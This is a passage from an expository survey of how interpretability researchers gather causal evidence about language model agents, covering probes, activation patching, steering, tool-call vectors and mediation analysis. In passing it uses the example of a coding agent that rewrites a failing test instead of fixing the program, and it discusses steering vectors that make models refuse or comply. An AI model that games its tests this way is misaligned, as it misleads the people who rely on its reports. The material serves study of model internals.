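# Causal evidence for claims about internal mechanisms in language model agents

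## Language model agents and the claims made about their insides

A language model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and writes an action, such as a command for a tool. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result, until the model gives a final answer. These agents write software, browse websites and operate other programs.

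Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks to explain why an agent acts as it does. They measure and alter the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output, and some conclude that a particular part of the model causes the agent to call a tool, cheat on a task or deceive a user. How much evidence these causal claims need depends on their exact content, which part of the model they concern, and how long a stretch of the agent's work they cover.

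### The agent loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds prompts, executes tool calls and keeps records. A more general word is scaffold, which also takes in the instructions, tool descriptions and format templates that turn a model into an agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one after another. These tokens encode either a final answer or a request for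 a tool call. In this example, the model requests a command that prints the README file, which ends the first call. A call is one use of the model, from prompt to generated text. The scaffold runs the command, appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model to start the second call. One round of observation, model call and action is a step, and the sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a run. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

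The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as a function from a prompt to an answer, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, with no memory of earlier prompts. Anything that links one step to the next must therefore be in the new prompt or in the environment, for instance in a file that the agent has edited. In Codex, the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse stored computation. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter. If a researcher alters the model's computation during one call, the alteration ends with that call, unless the server later reuses computation stored while it was in place. Its effects last longer, in the text that the model wrote and in whatever its command did.

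Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe the agent loop with equations. In slightly different notation from theirs, the agent at step $t$ turns an observation into tokens $x_t$, updates its history $m_t = u(m_{t-1}, x_t)$ and chooses an action $a_t = \pi(m_t, x_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state, $E_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(E_t, a_t)$, which supplies the next observation. Most interpretability research studies the internals of $\pi$ at a single step $t$.

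### Inside one call

The model in the loop is a transformer, a network that consists of a stack of layers. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads the vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is its value after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell}$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

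A layer consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLP (feed-forward) blocks, which process the vector at each position separately. One well-understood type of attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. When a token A appears a second time, the head attends to the token B that followed A before and copies B forward as a prediction. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and appends it to the text. It then runs again for the next token, so a tool call of thirty tokens takes thirty passes.

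Activations are the numbers at a given layer and position. Layers only add to the residual stream, so its final value is the sum of the initial token vector and every layer's contribution. A researcher can therefore change one term while the rest of the network runs as usual. Ablation removes a component's contribution, activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen vector.

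### From decoding to conduct

Suppose a coding agent sometimes responds to a failing test by rewriting the test instead of fixing the program. A researcher who looks inside the model for the source of this behaviour could make any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Activations at layer 20 reveal whether the agent is about to rewrite the test | A classifier predicts the choice correctly on new cases |
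| Effect of an intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the agent rewrites the test | Outputs differ between the altered and the unaltered computation |
| Mediation | The failing test leads to the rewriting by way of those activations | Part of the failing test's effect passes through them |
| Algorithm | The model estimates the effort of each option and picks the cheaper one | Changes to matching parts of the network have the results that the algorithm predicts |
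| Conduct over a run | This mechanism explains the agent's cheating across fifty steps | The effect holds up while the agent reacts to the results of its own earlier actions |

Decodability is the easiest to establish. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top}a + b)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. High accuracy on new examples means that an outside observer can extract the information from the activations, but the model may not use it.

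Older work on probes gives reason to take that gap seriously. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe two results in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability. A linear probe can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, with more than 97% accuracy. But Hewitt and Liang found that probes of similar capacity also did well on randomly assigned labels, which training would not lead a model to encode. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and found no correlation between how well a probe could identify a property and how much erasing it worsened BERT's word predictions.

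Everyday wording tends to hide this gap. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, follow philosophical usage and define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On that definition, anyone who says "the model represents the goal" is claiming that the model uses the information, which a probe alone cannot establish.

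### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions onto a three-rung ladder. The first rung is association, or whether A and B go together. The second is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The third is counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different in one particular case had A been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one.

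Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models, together with two terms from statistics. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question. It is identifiable if the available evidence, given the researcher's assumptions, rules out all values but one. Often the evidence leaves several explanations that would have produced the same measurements. For example, many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions in the activations, so researchers cannot determine from accuracy alone which direction, if any, the model uses.

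Their worked example is refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The question of association is whether knowing $h$ helps to predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

A positive answer shows that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other property of the request that affects both $h$ and the decision to refuse. In that case, $h$ would predict refusal without contributing to it.

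To rule this out, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and lets the rest of the network run. Pearl's notation for such an act is $do(\cdot)$, and the comparison is between

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y).$$

If refusals become more or less frequent after the intervention, then intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The layer may not be the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways could produce the same effect. The result also does not guarantee how the model will respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

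The counterfactual question concerns a single event. Given a prompt $x_0$ that jailbroke the model, the researcher asks which changed activations $\tilde{h}$ would have made the output $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ a refusal. The answer applies to that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions. Pearl's method is to infer the background factors that produced the observed event, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those factors held constant. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

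For raw activations this seems too strict. A pass through a transformer is a known function of the prompt and the weights, so a researcher can obtain the counterfactual output directly by rerunning $x_0$ with one vector replaced and the random choice of tokens kept the same. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Their caution is more justified when the claim is about a concept. "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" makes sense only once someone specifies which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and what else stays fixed. Agents are also harder to test in practice, because a live website may have changed by the time the researcher reruns the task.

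In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung that the paper's wording suggested. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supported, typically because researchers had patched or ablated components and then wrote about "the circuit" or what the model "encodes". This figure is uncertain because language models did the coding under human oversight and agreed only moderately with one another, and because hedged statements were counted as if they had no hedge. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the rate to 47.0%. The study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as proof that the underlying findings are unreliable.

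### How much evidence exists for agents

van Duijn and colleagues sort the research on machine cognition by a similar scheme, with behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence. They illustrate it with a psychological test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Behavioural evidence is the model's answer when asked where Maxi will look. Representational evidence would be a probe that can read from the activations where Maxi *believes* the chocolate to be, separately from where it is. For mechanistic evidence, a researcher would shift the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the model's answer follows.

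For language models outside an agent loop, the textbook reports some evidence at all three levels, with the strongest representational and mechanistic results in narrow domains such as board games. For example, researchers decoded the state of the board from the activations of a model that predicts Othello moves, and editing that internal representation changed the model's moves. For agents studied in interaction, representational and mechanistic evidence is mostly absent. The textbook's overview lists no mechanistic evidence for agents in any of its five topics (linguistic understanding, world models, reasoning about other minds, self-knowledge and consciousness). Such work requires access to a model's weights, which confines most researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

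This overview concerns cognitive capacities and cites only representative studies, so it is not a full survey of interpretability research on agents. However, Aghzal and colleagues, who work in the field, similarly conclude that earlier mechanistic work on sequential decisions used toy environments or static settings. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites, where 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to page elements that were not on the list of available actions. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. This means the probe ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By itself, this result is evidence of association, measured one step at a time.

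A study of a simpler agent shows how easily a claim can go beyond such evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. The prompt showed the entire maze as text, one token per cell. Probes on the model's activations recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as several of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered.

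The goal's position is already in the prompt, so some trace of it is to be expected in the activations whether or not the model uses that trace to choose a move. Finding the goal with a probe therefore does not show that the goal drives the action. The map was also not linearly readable, and the more powerful a probe is, the more it may be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations. Decoding future moves does not establish planning either, since *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about what comes later may simply help with the current prediction.

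Arghal and colleagues ran experiments that support causal claims about the effects of the prompt. In one variant, they placed a key in a maze that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Varying the objects in a maze can show that they influence the agent's route, but not which activations carry that influence.

A direct test of the goal claim would copy the Othello experiment. The researcher would alter the activations so that the probe reads a different goal square, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the agent heads for the new square. Even a clear success would be evidence about only one move. The scaffold sends a new prompt containing the original goal at the next step, so the agent may head back toward that goal unless the researcher repeats the alteration at every call.

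## Changing activations within a single model call

To find out what a set of activations does, a researcher runs the same network twice, once normally and once with those activations changed, and compares the outputs. Activation patching, ablation and steering each replace them with a different kind of value, and the choice of replacement largely determines which question the researcher can answer.

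### Three kinds of edit

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of one component, such as an MLP block, with the saved version, and lets the later layers compute from there. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark that later layers use. Repeating this for every layer and token position shows where the information is.

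What copying activations between prompts tests depends on the direction. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest clean and the other one corrupt. Copying clean activations into the corrupt run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Suppose the model answers correctly only when components A and B are both right. Denoising A alone changes nothing, because B is still wrong, but noising A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough, denoising A alone restores the answer and noising A alone changes nothing. Some attention heads act as backups that take over when another head fails. McGrath and colleagues found that backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so disrupting the main head can make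 it look less important than it is.

Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks how the model's answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement removes all the information the component was carrying, so a component that marks the text as English could look as important to the Colosseum question as one that identifies the landmark.

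In steering, the researcher adds a vector $s$ to the activations at some layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, study vectors that make a model refuse requests or comply with them. In one of their methods, difference in means, they average the activations over 128 harmful prompts and subtract the average over 128 harmless ones. They then add the result at every token of the prompt and response.

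### How the set-up changes the answer

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt is an Italian translation of "The Colosseum is in", patching shows where the model keeps track of the language. If the prompts end in "in the city of" and "in the country of", it shows where the model determines which fact to recall.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used activation patching to study what models do when a comment contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two variants of each, one with a changed comment or name (for instance, "even" became "odd") and one with changed code (for instance, 0 became 1). Patching with the first variant traces the influence of the wording, and patching with the second traces the influence of the code. Every change kept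 the number of tokens the same so that patches copied activations between corresponding words. When the models predicted a function's output, the positions that mattered shifted from the changed text in early layers, through a few intermediate tokens, to the end of the prompt in late layers.

Which components appear to matter can also depend on how the corrupt prompt is made. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested two methods, swapping key tokens for similar ones and adding random noise to those tokens' vectors. With noise, GPT-2 XL appeared to recall facts mainly in MLP blocks around layer 16. The peak there was two to five times as high as with swapped tokens, where it hardly stood out. In a smaller GPT-2, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and noise made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect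 that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, and they recommend swapping tokens.

Their preferred output metric is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities. With $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, and with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower as the clean one, the normalised effect of a patch is

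$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Probability is a worse metric because it can hide components that work against the right answer. But the logit difference can shift a lot without changing which token the model picks, so studies of agent behavior also need to count how often the choice changes.

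### The tool-call vector

In an agent's prompt, the scaffold surrounds the request with so much other text that the minimal contrast is not obvious. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a contrast of a single word. Their main model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that begins every tool call with the same special token. In non-thinking mode, this token comes first in the response whenever the model calls a tool, so a single prediction determines whether it calls one.

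The model often called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but could answer in text when asked to "discuss" it. Gong and colleagues used five execution verbs, such as "write" and "build", and five analysis verbs, such as "discuss" and "explore". They kept 500 pairs of coding prompts in which changing only the verb changed whether the model called a tool. They analysed 300 pairs and held out 200 for testing.

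They then patched the residual stream from the execution prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. In early layers the patch worked at the position of the verb. In later layers it worked at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its first output token. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position restored the tool call on every held-out prompt. Patching this position after the final layer would always transfer the decision, whatever the mechanism. The layer 24 result is informative because it shows that the decision is already present at this position with twelve layers remaining.

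Next, Gong and colleagues condensed the difference into one vector. With $x_i^c$ for the execution prompt of pair $i$, $x_i^*$ for the analysis prompt, and $h$ for the activation at layer 24 and the last position,

$$\mu_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^c) - h(x_i^*)\right].$$

They added $\mu_{\Delta}$ on held-out analysis prompts, subtracted it on held-out execution prompts, and let the remaining layers run. If $\bar{z}$ is the average logit of the token that opens a tool call, their normalised scores for sufficiency and necessity are

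$$\text{Suff} = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,*+\mu} - \bar{z}^{\,*}}{\bar{z}^{\,c} - \bar{z}^{\,*}}, \qquad \text{Necc} = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,c} - \bar{z}^{\,c-\mu}}{\bar{z}^{\,c} - \bar{z}^{\,*}}.$$

The average logit was 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts, a gap of 7.17. Addition raised the analysis average to 32.50, which gives a sufficiency of 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03. Subtraction lowered the execution average to 24.80, which gives a necessity of 1.04. Both interventions flipped the first token on every prompt.

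A separate experiment tested neighbouring layers, using a vector computed for each. After subtracting the vector, 45.7% of execution prompts still led to tool calls at layer 22, 12.0% at layer 23 and none at layer 24. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect at most layers, but at layer 24 a random vector induced tool calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, so some of these prompts were close enough to the boundary for a change in an arbitrary direction to trigger a tool call.

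The coding vector also worked for web search, SQL queries and email, which used new tool descriptions and verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". Gong and colleagues kept the vector's direction but adjusted its length using training examples from each new domain. A harder test used conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents solve simulated customer-service problems. The prompts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, with 16 to 43 tools available. The researchers held the earlier conversation fixed, applied the vector at its original strength and examined the first token of the next response.

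| Test in Qwen3-8B | Adding the vector induces a tool call | Subtracting it suppresses a tool call | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% | 18.7% and 2.3%, in the separate layer experiment |
| Web search, SQL, email | 100% | 100% | 0% and 0% |
| τ²-Bench conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% | 0% and 1.5% |
| Requests without an action verb | not tested | 93.1% | 16.2%, at 1.5 times the strength |

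The τ²-Bench result is good evidence that the vector matters beyond one-verb contrasts, because random vectors did almost nothing on that benchmark. But the effect is much less complete than on the coding prompts and varies between models. In Qwen3-14B, subtracting the model's own vector suppressed 97.0% of τ²-Bench tool calls. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtraction suppressed 88.4%, but addition induced tool calls on only 7.5% of text turns. The Qwen3.5-4B vector itself came from τ²-Bench conversations, and Gong and colleagues applied it at the input of the last layer, where an edit provides little evidence about how the model reached its decision.

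These tests end at the first token, so they do not show whether an induced tool call uses a suitable tool or valid arguments, or whether the agent then solves the task. They also do not show what happens when a model reasons in text before calling a tool, because its first token then no longer determines whether it calls one.

### What "necessary and sufficient" can mean

Gong and colleagues describe the vector as causally necessary and sufficient. For the coding prompts, sufficiency means that adding the vector produces a tool call when the other conditions, including the scaffold, are in place. Without the scaffold, there was practically no chance of a tool call even with execution verbs, and every test of the vector kept a scaffold in the prompt. In the τ²-Bench conversations, adding the vector raised the tool-call logit by an average of 19.42, but 30% of text turns still began with text.

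Necessity would ordinarily mean that no tool call happens without the vector. Subtracting $\mu_{\Delta}$ tests something slightly different, because it pushes the activation by a fixed amount however much of the direction was there to begin with. To ablate the direction, with $\hat{\mu} = \mu_{\Delta}/\lVert\mu_{\Delta}\rVert$, one would delete exactly the part of the activation that lies along it:

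$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat{\mu}^{\top}h)\,\hat{\mu}.$$

The subtraction result therefore shows that a push of this size can stop a tool call. In the τ²-Bench conversations, the model still made 63.3% of the tool calls despite the push. The push may have been too small to stop those calls, or the model may have reached the decision in another way.

A difference between two prompts also does not show which prompt causes it. When Gong and colleagues used neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of a tool call was already 0.85, so the model did not need "write" to switch tool use on. Analysis verbs lowered the probability to 0.004. The researchers then split the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into hundreds of thousands of features and turned off the five that most strongly opposed the tool-call vector. Tool calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when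 random features from the same layers were turned off. The vector therefore largely reflects the absence of a signal that no tool is needed. A verb's effect also depends on the available tool. "Review" led to tool calls on 4% of requests when the tool wrote files, and on 100% when it submitted reviews.

Another experiment tested whether earlier computation affects the decision through this direction. On analysis prompts, Gong and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 with those from the paired execution prompts, and tool calls rose from 3% to 95%. They then reset only the coordinate along $\hat{\mu}$ at layer 24 to its original value, and tool calls fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the direction carries the decision. The results were less clear in the reverse experiment on execution prompts, where the swap reduced tool calls only to 93%. Resetting every dimension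 except the coordinate along $\hat{\mu}$ then lowered them to 58%, so the other dimensions must also play a part.

An automated search for the responsible components found 18 whose outputs, copied from the execution run into the analysis run, recovered practically all of the task score. However, random sets of 18 components recovered 98% of it, which suggests that the signal can travel through many different sets. In a stricter test, only selected connections could carry activations from the execution run. A set of 2,000 connections that included all 18 components recovered none of the score, and it took 100,000 connections between 1,075 components to recover 81%. Researchers can redirect the decision with the vector alone, although the computation that supports the decision is spread widely through the network.

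Refusal steering looks similar in this respect. In three small models, Cheng and colleagues needed 8 to 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the output scores. In two of the models, vectors from three different methods pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42) but worked through largely the same connections. Setting 85 to 96% of a vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect. More than one vector can therefore steer effectively, and most of a vector's entries may contribute little.

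They also examined how the vector acts on attention heads. Each head computes scores, which determine the tokens it reads from, and values, which determine what it copies from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, so refusal steering works mainly through what the heads copy. The tool-call vector must work somewhat differently, because Gong and colleagues edit only the last position of the prompt, which leaves the values at all earlier positions unchanged. The edit can affect a later head at the last position only by changing which tokens the head reads from or what it copies from that position itself. This fits their finding that three heads attend more to the tool-format template on execution prompts, and that adding the vector restored these heads' support for a tool call.

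### Activations that the model never produces

An edit can change the output through a pathway that the model would not use without the edit. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural and edited activations for three common methods, including patching along a difference in means. All three methods produced activations that diverged from the natural distribution.

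They illustrate the danger with a tiny network that reads four activations and answers "class A" if any of three hidden units fires. The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. One hidden unit computes $\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for all four. The difference in means between the classes is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B vector gives

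$$(0,0,1,0) + (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5).$$

The silent unit now computes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the network outputs "class A". The steering has worked, but the two units that respond to natural members of class A remain at zero. If the researcher moves the edited vector to the nearest point between the two natural class A vectors, the unit that steering activated falls silent again and the output returns to B.

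Edits that push activations outside their natural range are often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the affected dimensions. Other edits look harmless on the tested prompts and change the output only in another context, which would be easy to miss in an agent because it handles so many different prompts. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training an intervention to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that the method lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't rule it out.

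For the tool-call vector, the concern is greatest on prompts other than those it was derived from. Over the 300 analysed pairs, adding the vector moves the average analysis activation exactly onto the average execution activation, although individual activations may still be unusual. In the τ²-Bench conversations, the same vector raised the tool-call logit more than 2.5 times as much as it did on the coding prompts. An increase that large is a reason to compare the edited activations with those from natural tool calls in the same conversations.

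### When one direction does more than the whole

In subspace patching, the researcher copies only part of an activation. For a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length one, the patch from input A into input B is

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. The direction $v$ may combine two parts, one that differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally does not vary.

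The paper's example is a network that turns a number $x$ into the hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected (it has no effect on the output), $h_2$ is dormant (it is 0 for every input), and $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 but replaces the component of the hidden activations along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value for the input 5. The hidden activations change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch gives the same output as the input 5 would, although it does not change $h_3$.

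Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone. The correct last word is "Mary". They used a method called distributed alignment search to train a direction in one MLP block to carry the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

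Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the training method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how information is distributed across a network. They also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the job of choosing the name, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

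Wu and colleagues also apply the test to $h_3$ in the small network. After removing the ignored part, they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that is clearly right. They get 1.8 because they leave the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. But the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block has hundreds of outputs.

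Later work provides a more general way to approach the dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take the effect of patching the whole activation, $G$, as the reference, because that patch involves no training. If $e(v)$ is the effect of patching along $v$ and $e(v^{\perp})$ is the effect of patching all the remaining dimensions, they prove that, to a first approximation,

$$e(v) + e(v^{\perp}) \approx G.$$

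A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole component only if the rest of the component has an opposing effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP block would have to contribute about −55% to bring 46.7% down to −8%. Makelov and colleagues had noted that one can equally describe their finding as two parts whose effects normally cancel out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of these excess effects to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the desired output as likely as possible, which favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally offset. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most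 of the excess.

Gong and colleagues computed the tool-call vector from activations alone, without training it to have a large effect, so this source of inflation does not apply. They also had the right baseline for the coding prompts, where patching the whole activation restored the tool call as reliably as adding the vector did. The τ²-Bench conversations have no paired prompt from which to copy a whole activation, so a researcher would first have to construct a second conversation that differs only in whether it calls for a tool.

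## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a component

A successful patch shows that changing a component can change the output, but not how much of the difference between two prompts normally reaches the output through that component. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes, defines that share. By its definitions, the two directions of patching in a language model measure different quantities, and for some components the two results differ by several times the size of one of them.

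### From aspirin to attention heads

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with and without it. Its indirect effect is the part that passes through aspirin, the mediator, and its direct effect is the part that does not.

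Let $a$ stand for treatment and $a'$ for no treatment. $M(a)$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take if treated, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the outcome if the patient received the drug but took only as much aspirin as without it. $Y(a)$ is short for $Y(a, M(a))$. Pearl's definitions for one patient, which researchers then average over many, are

$$\text{total effect} = Y(a) - Y(a'),$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a'),$$

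$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

"Natural" means that each patient's aspirin intake is the amount that patient would have chosen, either with the drug or without it, rather than a dose the researcher sets for everyone.

Direct and indirect effects are hard to measure in people. A doctor cannot give an untreated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment without first finding out that amount. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that randomising only the treatment cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. In a neural network, however, a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary and set the activations to any values.

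Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They treated a change in the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They express the total effect as a relative change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

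In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio independently, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, an effect of 3. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio, so on that scale the two contributions add up. Whether components appear to interact therefore depends partly on the metric.

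The result also depends on what the researcher treats as a mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey interpretability research according to this choice. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but each one serves many functions. A researcher can also test neurons and attention heads one by one, although most of them respond to several unrelated things. A direction such as the tool-call vector may match a single concept better, but there are infinitely many possible directions. Mueller and colleagues point out that finding a suitable one usually requires training extra parameters or careful manual work, either of which can introduce errors.

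### Denoising and noising measure different quantities

In a patching experiment, $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ is the corrupt prompt and $M$ is the component under study. The effects of denoising (clean activation into the corrupt run) and noising (the reverse) are

$$D = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \quad \text{and} \quad N = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

Many researchers have treated these as two estimates of the same thing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they differ by an interaction effect:

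$$\text{INT} = N - D = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

$D$ is called the pure indirect effect. Noising measures the pure indirect effect plus INT, the change in the component's effect when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupt one. INT is positive if the component has a larger effect in the clean context and negative if it has a smaller one. The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, INT and the direct effect $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$.

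To see the difference, suppose that the component, $M$, and the rest of the model, $B$, each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one.

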